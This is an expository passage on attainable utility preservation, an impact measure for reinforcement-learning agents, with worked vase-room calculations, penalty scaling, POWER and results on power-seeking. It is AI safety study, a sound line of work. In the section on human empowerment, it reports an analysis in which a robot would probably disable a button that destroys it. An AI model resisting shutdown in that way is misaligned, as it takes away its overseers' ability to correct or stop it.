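# Attainable utility and the no-op baseline in impact measures for Markov decision processes

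## Markov decision processes, optimal value and the problem of side effects

An impact measure is a penalty that a designer adds to an artificial agent's objective so that the agent will not change its surroundings more than its task requires. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, introduced attainable utility preservation, one family of these measures. It measures an action's impact by how much the action changes the best score the agent could still reach on other goals, compared with doing nothing for one step.

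### The side-effect problem

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is rewarded for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its way. They expect the robot to knock the vase over, because the reward depends only on the box, and going around the vase takes longer and earns no extra reward. The designer left the vase out of the reward function, which has the same effect as declaring it worthless.

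Subtracting reward for a broken vase discourages the robot from breaking the vase, but not from shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls or anything else in the room that nobody thought of. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, regard writing out all such constraints as laborious and brittle. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, go further and hold that any model of a complex real setting, whether handwritten or learned, will leave something out. If they are right, careful design can reduce side effects but not eliminate them.

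Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain side effects by splitting the reward function into two parts. One part covers the task, which designers find relatively easy to specify because they built the agent with it in mind. The other covers how the agent should treat everything else, and most of the omissions are there. They also set aside damage caused by the agent's mistakes while it is still learning. The side effects they consider would remain even if the agent maximised its reward perfectly, and a better maximiser may well break the vase more reliably.

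Leike and colleagues built a small test of this. The agent moves around a grid of at most ten by ten cells, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 on reaching a goal cell. A box that the agent can push but not pull stands in the way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently. A longer route pushes it sideways, so that it can still be moved back. A second score, hidden from the agent, deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. On this and three related problems, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time learned, with some tuning, to maximise the visible reward quite well, but did poorly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues say this is unsurprising, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a score it could not observe. The test is mainly useful for measuring the gap between the written reward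 and the intended one.

These problems would matter less if designers could always fix them afterwards. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game: the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers notice what went wrong and supply a better one. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place does badly in only one round, but one that smashes expensive equipment also does badly in later rounds, because it cannot make widgets with broken equipment even under a perfect reward function.

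### The frame problem, and a default against change

Amodei and colleagues say in a footnote that the difficulty seems related to the frame problem, an old puzzle in logic-based AI. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) calls side-effect avoidance a version of the frame problem. The comparison is useful within limits.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised the frame problem in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. Another rule can exclude this, but M actions and N properties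 would require almost M × N such rules. Logicians have since more or less solved the technical problem by finding ways to formalise the default assumption that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

That puzzle concerns what stays the same after an action, whereas the vase example concerns what should stay the same. Solving the first problem doesn't solve the second, because a robot could predict the broken vase in every detail and break it anyway. But the same kind of remedy seems natural for both. Instead of listing everything the agent must leave alone, we can give it a general default against change and let the task override that default where necessary.

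An impact measure assigns a number to how much the agent has changed its environment, and the designer subtracts that number, multiplied by some weight, from the task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* why they prefer a penalty to a ban. An agent that makes an omelette must break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase, so a rule against irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however large the reward. A large reward can outweigh a penalty, so with a suitable weight the agent breaks the eggs but walks round the vase, which takes only a little longer.

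Amodei and colleagues argue that the present state of the world may already reflect human preferences, so disruptions will do harm on average. Many changes are still welcome, so Lindner and colleagues treat a penalty on large changes as only a coarse approximation to the part of the reward function that the designer left out.

A worse difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. A spinning fan could be a constant feature of the room or a constantly changing one, and Amodei and colleagues point out that the answer may depend on how the designer represents the state. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made much the same complaint about the logicians' default. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so that switching off one fridge changes an astronomical number of things. Any count of altered features therefore depends on which features are listed. Turner proposes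 looking instead at what the agent could still accomplish, which replaces the list of features with a list of goals but can be defined exactly.

### The Markov decision process

The definition requires a model of sequential choice. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩.

- S is the set of states, the ways the world can be.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
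- T is the transition function. Given a state s and an action a, T(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state.
- R is the reward function, which pays the number R(s, a) when the agent takes action a in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include whatever still matters about the past. If a vase broke an hour ago, the present state must show that it is broken.

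Work on attainable utility also assumes that A contains a no-op action, ∅, which makes the agent do nothing for one time step. Krakovna and colleagues treat ∅ as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Attainable utility measures compare the agent's other actions with ∅.

A policy is a rule for choosing. For every state it gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. An agent that follows a policy passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, takes actions a₀, a₁, a₂, and collects a reward each time. The discounted return adds these rewards up:

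R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now, since 0.9¹⁰ is roughly 0.35. Discounting also keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

Chance can enter through the transitions or through the policy, so the sensible thing to compare is the expected return. The **optimal value** V*_R(s) is the largest expected discounted return, counted in reward R, that any policy can collect starting from s. The **Q-value** Q*_R(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action has to be a and every later action is the best available:

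Q*_R(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V*_R(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities in T(s, a). The equation adds the action's immediate reward to the discounted average value of the next state.

The best an agent can do from s is to start with the best action, so V*_R(s) is simply the largest Q-value at s. Substituting one formula into the other gives the Bellman optimality equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

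V*_R(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · E[V*_R(s′)] }

The unknown V*_R appears on both sides of this equation, and there is one such equation for every state. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, exactly one set of values satisfies them all.

V*_R(s), also called attainable utility, is the reward the agent could collect if it pursued R from state s, regardless of what it is actually doing. A robot that moves boxes all day still has an optimal value for watering plants, and that value drops if someone takes away the watering can. The subscript R is needed because each reward function has its own V*, even in the same room with the same transitions.

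### A room with three states

The vase room reduces to three states. In I the vase is intact and the agent is at its starting point. In J the vase is intact and the agent is on the far side. In B the vase is broken, permanently. From I, the action "detour" takes the agent round the vase to J, and "break" takes it straight across, through the vase, to B. From J, the action "back" returns it to I. Every other choice, including ∅, leaves the state as it is. There is no chance involved, so each state and action has one definite successor:

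| State | detour | break | back | ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | J | B | I | I |
| J | J | J | I | J |
| B | B | B | B | B |

Let γ = 0.9, and let rewards depend only on the state in which the agent acts. The reward function R_vase gives 1 per step while the vase is intact and 0 once it is broken.

Every action in state B gives a reward of 0 and leads back to B, so the Bellman equation is V*_vase(B) = 0 + 0.9 × V*_vase(B), whose only solution is V*_vase(B) = 0.

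Now take I. The agent can choose ∅ for ever, which pays 1 per step, and no policy can do better than 1 per step. Write x for the value of I. Choosing ∅ pays 1 and leads back to I, so x = 1 + 0.9x, which gives 0.1x = 1 and x = 10. The value of J is 10 by the same reasoning. It remains to check that "break" is not somehow better. Its Q-value is 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, far below 10. (The 1 is there because the vase is still whole at the moment the agent acts. Rewards go by the state the agent is leaving, so the loss begins one step later.)

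The optimal value of the vase reward is 10 from I and 0 from B, so breaking the vase lowers it by 10, even though nobody has asked the agent to look after the vase.

A reward function for the task itself, R_cross, gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent has crossed the room by either route, and 0 before that. The agent can stay in J or B for ever, receiving 1 per step, so each state has a value of 10. From I, "detour" and "break" both give 0 immediately and lead to a state with value 10, so both have a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. An optimal agent therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other. A real detour would presumably take a little longer than the straight route, in which case an optimal agent would break the vase.

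### Learning the values by trial

These calculations used the full table of transitions. An agent often starts without one. Q-learning, for which Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved a convergence theorem, lets it estimate Q-values from experience alone. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and fills it at first with arbitrary numbers. Whenever it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, it moves the entry for (s, a) part of the way towards a fresh estimate:

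new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · { r + γ · max over b of Q(s′, b) }

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the table starts at zero, α is 0.5, and the agent chooses ∅ twice in state I under the vase reward. The first trial moves Q(I, ∅) to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The second moves it to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.975, still far below the true value of 10.

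Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the true Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. An actual agent tries each action only finitely many times, so a learned table is always an approximation.

The update does not depend on why the agent chose action a. The same experience can therefore train a separate table for each of several reward functions, as long as the agent can tell what reward each function would have given. Turner and colleagues do this in *Conservative Agency*. However, the theorem guarantees convergence only for look-up tables, and Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when the agent stores its estimates in some other form. The vase room needs a table of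 twelve entries, but an environment with billions of states needs some other form of storage, which the theorem does not cover.

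## Attainable utility as the optimal value of a reward function

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues use "attainable utility" and "optimal value" for the same quantity, V*_R(s). The definition therefore assumes that the agent would pursue R perfectly. A robot that has never learned to water plants can still have a high attainable utility for watering them, as long as some policy would get the plants watered. In practice, Turner and colleagues approximate the optimal Q-values with learned ones.

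The definition also concerns only what the agent itself can do. If a robot locks a cupboard and keeps the code, it can still get everything inside, so its attainable utilities don't change, even though everyone else in the house can no longer use the cupboard.

A high attainable utility does not mean that R is worth pursuing. A reward for broken vases has an optimal value in every state, computed the same way as for a reward for intact vases.

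### Three rewards in the vase room

We can define three auxiliary rewards in the vase room, again with γ = 0.9. R₁, the vase reward, gives 1 per step in I (the starting point) and J (the far side), where the vase is intact. R₂ gives 1 per step in I only, and R₃ gives 1 per step in B only, where the vase is broken.

For R₂, the agent can stay in I forever, so the value of I is 10. From J it must first go back to I, so the value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. From B it can never return, so the value is 0. For R₃, the agent can stay in B forever, so the value of B is 10. From I it can break the vase at once, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. From J it needs one more step, so the value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

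| Reward | Value at I | Value at J | Value at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ (intact vase) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| R₂ (starting point, intact vase) | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| R₃ (broken vase) | 9 | 8.1 | 10 |

Each column gives a state's coordinates in a space with one dimension per reward. I is the point (10, 10, 9), J is (10, 9, 8.1) and B is (0, 0, 10). Turner and colleagues call this a state embedding in *Conservative Agency*. I and J differ by an average of only about 0.63 per coordinate, while I and B differ by an average of 7. Crossing the room changes the agent's position but hardly changes what it could go on to achieve. The AUP penalty uses distances of this kind.

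The map depends on the choice of rewards. With R₁ alone, I and J would fall on the same point. With R₃ alone, B would be only 1 away from I, so breaking the vase would look minor.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) shows that if two actions lead to different probability distributions over the next state, the expected optimal values after them differ for almost every reward function drawn from a continuous distribution. R₁ is an exception because it gives the same reward in I and J. If the reward in J were 1.01 instead of 1, the optimal value of J would be 10.1 and that of I would be 10.09.

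### From histories to states

Turner first published the idea in 2018, as TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, in the post *Towards a New Impact Measure*. That version uses histories of actions and observations instead of states. The agent alternates between acting and receiving an observation, and a utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. The agent also has a model that gives the probability of each next observation.

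The post calls the attainable value of u after an action an "m-step expectimax". The calculation starts m steps ahead and works backwards. It averages over the possible last observations, picks the best action before them, and repeats this until it reaches the present. The result is the expected u of the best m-step plan, where the plan can depend on what the agent observes along the way.

In principle, the post considers every computable utility function that assigns 0 to an empty record. After shutdown, an agent receives an empty record, so it can no longer score on any of these functions.

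One theorem in TurnTrout's post, "No free attainable utility", holds that an action which changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, compared with doing nothing (∅), must also change the attainability of some other utility function. A commenter objected that the proof was unclear and offered a simpler one, in which a utility function u assigns one number to every history that begins with the action and a different number to every history that begins with ∅. This proof works, but it shows how little the theorem establishes, because such a u rewards the action for its own sake and nobody needs to care about it.

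*Conservative Agency* moved the idea into MDPs and dropped most of the earlier formalism. It replaced the collection of all computable utilities with a finite auxiliary set, and the fixed horizon with discounting. It also replaced the nested calculation with the Bellman equation, so an agent could learn attainable utilities by Q-learning.

The drawback is that a reward can now depend on the past only through what the state records. A utility function over histories can easily express "nobody ever moved the vase", but a reward function in an MDP can do so only if the state has a separate entry recording whether anyone has moved it.

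### Rewards for arriving at a state

Krakovna and colleagues measure side effects by how hard it has become to reach states. They define the reachability of a state y from a state s as

reach(s; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from s to y. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. This makes it an optimal value, for a reward that pays 1 on arrival at y and nothing at any other time.

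The rewards in the table pay on every step instead, but they are closely related. The reachability of B is 0.9 from I, 0.81 from J and 1 from B, exactly a tenth of the R₃ values. The reason is simple. An agent that gets paid only in y earns nothing before it first arrives, and after that the best it can do is the optimal value of y itself. So, writing V*_y for the optimal value of a reward that pays 1 per step in y and 0 elsewhere,

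V*_y(s) = reach(s; y) · V*_y(y)

The factor V*_y(y) is 10 if the agent can stay in y for ever, but only 1 if it can pass through y just once. States where the agent can stay would therefore count for more in an average over many target states. Krakovna and colleagues accordingly say that attainable utility generalises relative reachability if there is one reward function per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot return to that state later in the same episode. Every factor is then 1. The vase room does not meet this condition, but the agent can stay in any of its three states, so every factor is 10 and only the scale changes.

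Rewards can also express things that the reachability of a single state cannot. Moving from I to J lowers the reachability of I from 1 to 0.9, but the value of R₁ is 10 in both states, so someone who cares only about the vase has lost nothing.

### Why reversible moves cost little

If the agent can undo a move quickly, the move cannot have changed any attainable utility very much. Suppose that each of two states s and s′ can reach the other with certainty within k steps, and that R pays between 0 and 1 per step. Then

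|V*_R(s) − V*_R(s′)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix, and the argument is short.

- An agent in s can go to s′ first and pursue R from there. The journey takes at most k steps and cannot cost it any reward, because no payment is negative. Hence V*_R(s) ≥ γᵏ · V*_R(s′).
- It follows that V*_R(s′) exceeds V*_R(s) by at most (1 − γᵏ) · V*_R(s′).
- No optimal value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), the worth of a reward of 1 on every step, which gives the bound. Exchanging s and s′ gives the same limit in the other direction.

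In the vase room, I and J are one step apart in each direction, so k = 1 and the bound is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The actual differences in optimal value are 0 for R₁, 1 for R₂ and 0.9 for R₃. The difference for R₂ equals the bound, so no smaller bound holds in general. There is no way back from B to I, so the only remaining bound is the largest possible value, 10. The optimal values for R₁ and R₂ both drop by 10 when the vase breaks.

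The bound is small when a move can be undone in few steps relative to the agent's discount horizon. For a move that takes k steps to undo, the bound is 1 − γᵏ as a share of the largest possible value. With γ = 0.9, a move that takes ten steps to undo could still reduce attainable utility by up to 65% of that value. With γ = 0.996, the default setting in *Conservative Agency*, the figure is about 4%.

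The requirement that the agent can return to exactly the same state is also stricter than it sounds. In the box-pushing test of Leike and colleagues, the recommended route pushes the box sideways, where the agent can push it back. Krakovna and colleagues point out that pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so this does not exactly restore the original state and the bound does not apply. Attainable utility can still distinguish this route from the one that pushes the box into a corner, because the agent can then no longer earn any reward for having the box elsewhere.

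Turner and colleagues write that AUP in theory applies its penalty "in proportion to irreversibility". Their proposition is weaker, because it gives an upper bound on the penalty for reversible actions but no lower bound on the penalty for irreversible ones. Breaking the vase is permanent, yet it changes the value of R₃ by only 1, which is no more than the value of R₂ changes when the agent walks across the room.

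### POWER, an average over many rewards

An attainable utility belongs to one reward. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted a measure of how much an agent can do in general, and took power to mean the ability to achieve a range of goals. The obvious candidate is the average of V*_R(s) over some probability distribution D of reward functions. They found two faults in it. The average includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. They therefore subtract that reward and rescale:

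POWER_D(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

where E averages over reward functions R drawn from D.

Let D give each of the three rewards a probability of one third. In I, the difference V*_R − R is 9 for all three, and multiplying the average difference by 0.1/0.9 gives a POWER of 1. In J the differences are 9, 9 and 8.1, for a POWER of about 0.97. In B they are 0, 0 and 9, for a POWER of about 0.33. Breaking the vase reduces the agent's POWER by two thirds, even though it raises the attainable utility of R₃.

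These figures depend on D. If D assigns all its probability to R₃, then I and B both have a POWER of 1, so breaking the vase does not reduce POWER.

POWER differs from the optimal value of an average reward. The average of R₁, R₂ and R₃ is 2/3 in I and 1/3 in each of the other states. For this average reward, an agent starting in I does best by staying there, which gives a value of about 6.67. The average of the three optimal values at I is 9.67. This is higher because the agent can choose a different policy for each reward, as if it always knew which one applied. Turner calls the difference the value of reward information and proves that it is never negative. The difference is zero in B because the agent has no choices left there.

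POWER also differs from a set of attainable utilities because gains and losses can cancel in its average. If an action raises one optimal value by 5 and lowers another by 5, the average stays the same, although the agent's abilities have changed. Turner proves that the average absolute change across rewards is at least as large as the change in average optimal value. Penalizing the separate changes can therefore capture effects that penalizing the change in the average would miss.

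### The conjecture that optimal values are correlated

None of this explains why preserving one set of attainable utilities should protect a reward outside the set. The designers do not know the correct reward function, or they would have used it. Turner and colleagues hope that the optimal values of many reward functions rise and fall together, so that an agent that kept its ability to pursue arbitrary goals would usually also keep its ability to pursue the correct one.

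Turner and colleagues start from the everyday experience that unrelated goals often get in each other's way. Someone who goes hiking, for example, cannot reach the airport as quickly. In the 2018 post, TurnTrout speculated more boldly that the content of the utility functions might hardly matter, because a common "currency of power" helps with almost all of them. *Conservative Agency* asks whether the optimal value functions of a wide range of rewards are correlated. In the 2020 paper, Turner and colleagues say only that they "suspect" a heavy correlation, and they later described this as speculation.

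The vase room shows why the conjecture cannot cover every reward. Across the three states, the correlation between the values of R₁ and R₂ is about 0.996, but the correlation between the values of R₁ and R₃ is about −0.88. An agent that preserved only its ability to get reward from a broken vase would do a poor job of protecting intact ones.

Turner generalizes the difficulty by measuring a policy's loss under each reward function as a share of the gap between the best and worst values any policy could obtain. If the correct reward might be R or, equally, −R, then every policy loses at least half the gap in the worst case, unless the agent has information that identifies the correct one. The conjecture therefore has to be about typical rewards, and someone has to decide which rewards count as typical.

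*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* contains a theorem that comes fairly close. It covers every way of reassigning a reward function's values among the states. Suppose the agent's options in one state include a copy, with the states relabelled, of its options in another. Then the first state has the greater POWER under at least as many reassignments as the second does.

In the vase room, staying in I forever is such a copy of staying in B forever. If a reward function gives 1 only in I, only in J or only in B, the POWER of I is 1 in all three cases, while the POWER of B is 0 in the first two and 1 in the third.

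This result supports the idea that losing options is bad for most goals, but it gives every reassignment the same weight. The paper acknowledges that some may be much more likely than others in practice, since designers do not choose rewards at random. The theorem also concerns how many rewards favour a state. It does not show that a change in one attainable utility predicts the size of the change in another, which a small auxiliary set would need.

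The experimental support is indirect. In small grid environments, five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect. Turner and colleagues reason that without correlation, they would have had to draw an enormous number of rewards to find one resembling "don't have side effects".

That inference seems too quick. A randomly generated reward assigns a different value to nearly every state, so by Turner's own result almost any side effect will change its optimal value. AUP penalises changes in either direction, so the changes must be large enough but can differ in sign. Five random rewards could therefore work without much correlation in the ordinary sense.

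The unknown reward is provably protected in one case. Suppose the agent acts for t steps and can always return to its starting state with certainty within k steps. The designers then replace its policy with the best one for the correct reward. Turner proves that the share of the gap lost is at most 1 − γ^(t+k), whatever the correct reward is. With γ = 0.996, t = 10 and k = 5, this bound is about 6%. Turner calls it optimistic to assume that designers can install any policy they like.

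The proof requires the agent to be able to return to earlier states, and it does not use correlation. Turner and colleagues concede that irreversible dynamics often make returning impossible. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent whose task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. For such an agent, the case for monitoring arbitrary rewards still rests on the conjecture.

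### People's abilities instead of the agent's

Even a perfect correlation would only relate some of the agent's abilities to others. The robot that keeps the code to the cupboard would still not be penalised. In 2018 TurnTrout considered measuring what humanity can attain, but judged this complicated and used the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy, adding that they also gave more desirable behaviour.

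Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure people's abilities directly. A goal in their model is a set of states in which a person has what they want. The person's capability for that goal is 1 if the present state is in the set, and 0 if the world has reached a terminal state outside it. Otherwise, it is a discount factor times the expected capability in the next state. They describe this measure as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

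Their formula replaces the Bellman equation's maximum over actions with an expectation based on a model of how the person would really behave with that goal in mind, mistakes included, and of how the AI system and other people would behave. Extra options can therefore lower the value. In one constructed case, a robot decides how many options to offer someone who does not always pick the right one. The best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ how strongly the measure favours goals the person can attain dependably. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about 19. Under attainable utility, an extra option can never lower the value, because the measure assumes a perfect chooser, who ignores bad options.

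The robot with the cupboard code would score badly on this measure. But the designer has to supply a model of how people act for each goal they might have, and Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in this model could lead to wishful thinking. Their analysis so far covers small constructed cases and includes no experiments.

They also use the measure differently. AUP subtracts a penalty from a task reward, whereas their system's only task is to increase human power over the long term. In their analysis, a robot with this task would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroys it, because people would then permanently lose its help.

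## The penalty formula, its scaling and its variants

Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent's reward is the task reward minus a penalty for changing attainable utilities. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues define the penalty, the scale it is divided by, and the reward that the agent maximises.

### The 2019 definitions

The designer supplies the primary reward R, which describes the task, and a finite auxiliary set of other reward functions R₁, …, R_N. Write Q*_i for the optimal Q-value under R_i. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

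PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅)|

where the sum runs over the auxiliary set. Each term compares two futures. In one, the agent takes a now and pursues R_i perfectly from then on. In the other, it does nothing for one step and then pursues R_i perfectly. The absolute value makes a gain cost as much as an equal loss, which matters mostly for whether the agent accepts a shutdown.

The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, and so is the size of this sum. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by the agent's total attainable utility after a step of doing nothing:

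SCALE(s) = Σ Q*_i(s, ∅)

They require positive auxiliary rewards for this choice, which rules out division by zero. (The rewards in the vase room are sometimes 0, but SCALE is still positive in all three states.) The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ, at least 0, sets the strength of the penalty. Replacing R with R_AUP gives another ordinary MDP, so any method that solves MDPs can solve this one.

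### What the penalty compares

The definition allows auxiliary rewards that depend on the action as well as the state. If they depend on the state alone, as in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, both Q-values in each term contain the same immediate reward R_i(s), which cancels:

Q*_i(s, a) − Q*_i(s, ∅) = γ · { E[V*_i(s′) after a] − E[V*_i(s′) after ∅] }

When the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state, the immediate rewards cancel, and the penalty is γ times the total difference in expected attainable utility at the next state. If the rewards also depend on the action, an agent can incur a penalty for an action that changes nothing. In state I of the vase room, "back" and ∅ both leave the agent where it is, but an auxiliary reward of 1 for choosing "back" and 0 for anything else would give them Q-values of 10 and 9.

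The formula averages over possible outcomes before it takes the absolute value. Suppose a risky path from I breaks the vase with probability 0.47 and otherwise brings the agent to J. The value of R₃, the broken-vase reward, is 10 in B and 8.1 in J, so its expected value is about 9. Its value in I is also about 9, so the R₃ term nearly vanishes, although both possible outcomes change what the agent can attain. R₁, the intact-vase reward, still contributes about 4.2. If the auxiliary set contained only R₃, the penalty for this gamble would be close to zero.

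### Breaking the vase, in numbers

With γ = 0.9 and the three auxiliary rewards of the vase room, the figures for state I are:

| Action at I | Q*₁ | Q*₂ | Q*₃ | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 10 | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| detour | 10 | 9.1 | 7.29 | 1.71 | 0.061 |
| break | 1 | 1 | 9 | 18.9 | 0.673 |

The ∅ row adds up to a SCALE of 28.1. For "break", the first two rewards each give 1 when the agent acts and nothing afterwards, so the attainable value of each falls by 9. The value for the third rises by 0.9. The absolute changes add up to 18.9, about eleven times the penalty for the detour.

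Now suppose the primary reward is 1 for "break", 0.9 for "detour" and 0 for ∅. Without a penalty, the agent breaks the vase. With the penalty, "break" scores 1 − 0.673λ and "detour" scores 0.9 − 0.061λ, so "detour" scores higher than "break" when λ is above about 0.16. At λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, "detour" scores 0.86 and "break" scores 0.55.

This compares only single steps, but the agent maximises the discounted sum of R_AUP over time, and an action's benefit may recur while its penalty applies only once. Suppose instead that the primary reward is 1 on every step in B, 0.9 on every step in J and 0 in I. Before the penalty, breaking the vase is worth 9 and the detour is worth 8.1. The gap is now 0.9 instead of 0.1, so λ must exceed about 1.47 before the agent prefers the detour. After the vase breaks, the penalty is always zero, because every action in B leads back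 to B.

### Properties of the scaled penalty

The penalty for doing nothing is always zero, because each term becomes Q*_i(s, ∅) − Q*_i(s, ∅). With state-based rewards, the penalty is also zero for any action that has the same consequences as ∅.

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by the same positive constant c multiplies every Q-value by c, and so also PENALTY and SCALE, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio can change if the constants differ. Multiplying R₃ alone by 10 raises the penalty for "break" to 27 and SCALE to 101, so the scaled penalty falls from 0.673 to 0.267. The designer still has to choose the relative units of the auxiliary rewards, and a reward with large values can outweigh the others.

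Adding a constant b to every auxiliary reward changes the ratio. It raises every Q-value by b/(1 − γ), which increases SCALE but leaves the differences in PENALTY unchanged. With b = 1, SCALE rises from 28.1 to 58.1, and the scaled penalty for "break" falls from 0.673 to 0.325. This happens even though an agent pursuing any one of these rewards would behave exactly as before, since a constant added at every step of an endless task favours no policy over another.

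Turner and colleagues prove full invariance, under both adding and multiplying by constants, only for the case where SCALE is itself a penalty. The designer might pick some mild action and divide by PENALTY(s, mild action). If that action is "detour", the scaled penalties at I are 1 for "detour" and about 11 for "break", and adding a constant changes neither. This method requires the mild action to have a positive penalty in every state. In J and B, "detour" does nothing, so its penalty is zero and the division fails.

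Dividing by the sum also limits the penalty for damage. If no auxiliary reward is ever negative, the agent can lose at most Q*_i(s, ∅) on R_i, so an action that only lowers attainable utilities has a scaled penalty of at most 1 and reduces the agent's reward by at most λ. In a one-step comparison with ∅, a primary reward greater than λ can therefore outweigh the penalty even if the action reduces every attainable utility to zero. SCALE grows with the agent's abilities, so a more capable agent receives a smaller penalty for the same absolute loss.

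In any state that ∅ leaves unchanged, gains have a much lower limit than losses. No action's Q-value can exceed V*_i(s). With non-negative rewards, Q*_i(s, ∅) is at least γ · V*_i(s), since the agent can resume from the same state one step later. A gain is therefore at most (1 − γ) · V*_i(s), or a tenth of the attainable utility when γ = 0.9. This is why "break" raises the value of R₃ by only 0.9: an agent rewarded for a broken vase could break it on the next step, so breaking it now saves only one step. When inaction leaves the state unchanged, the AUP penalty therefore falls mostly on losses, even though it uses the absolute value. Rollouts, which simulate several further steps of inaction, let larger gains count.

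### What λ does

Solving the definition for λ shows when an action with a positive penalty gives less immediate R_AUP than ∅:

λ > { R(s, a) − R(s, ∅) } · SCALE(s) / PENALTY(s, a)

In the one-step example, the thresholds are about 1.5 for "break" and 14.8 for "detour". Overman and Bayati (2026) prove a general version in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Their penalty has the same form but omits SCALE and replaces the Q-values with any scoring functions the designer chooses, such as ratings from a language model. If there are finitely many states and actions and every action other than the baseline has a positive penalty, some finite λ makes the baseline action the best choice in every state.

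The condition about positive penalties matters because "back" has zero penalty at I in the vase room, so no λ would deter the agent from it if it earned a reward. The result also assumes an agent that picks the action with the best penalised score at the current step. The threshold can be much higher for an agent that maximises R_AUP over the long run. Under R_cross, which gives a reward of 1 per step once the agent is across the room, the detour is worth 9 before the penalty, and staying put becomes optimal only when λ exceeds about 148.

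Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. This works well in the one-step example. The detour becomes worthwhile when λ falls to 14.8, and the agent prefers it to "break" until λ falls to about 0.16, so the designer has a ninetyfold range in which to stop. That range exists because the agent has a lower-impact way to do the task. If the only way across the room led through the vase, the agent would break the vase at the first λ low enough for it to cross.

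Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the system is running. After each step, someone measures a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and λ is updated to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the tolerated average loss and η is a step size. λ therefore rises when the loss exceeds α and falls when the loss is below it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss is at most α, even if an adversary chooses the states, provided that their conditions for the finite threshold hold and the baseline action is always harmless. But the rule responds only to harm that has already happened, so it is poorly suited to preventing irreparable damage.

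There is less agreement on what λ means. Turner and colleagues say, "loosely speaking", that it expresses how far the designer thinks R might be misspecified. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a coefficient from a different consideration. Their agent does not know the true reward at first, but learns it with probability p on each step. Until then, its best policy is the one that maximises

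(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V*_R(s)]

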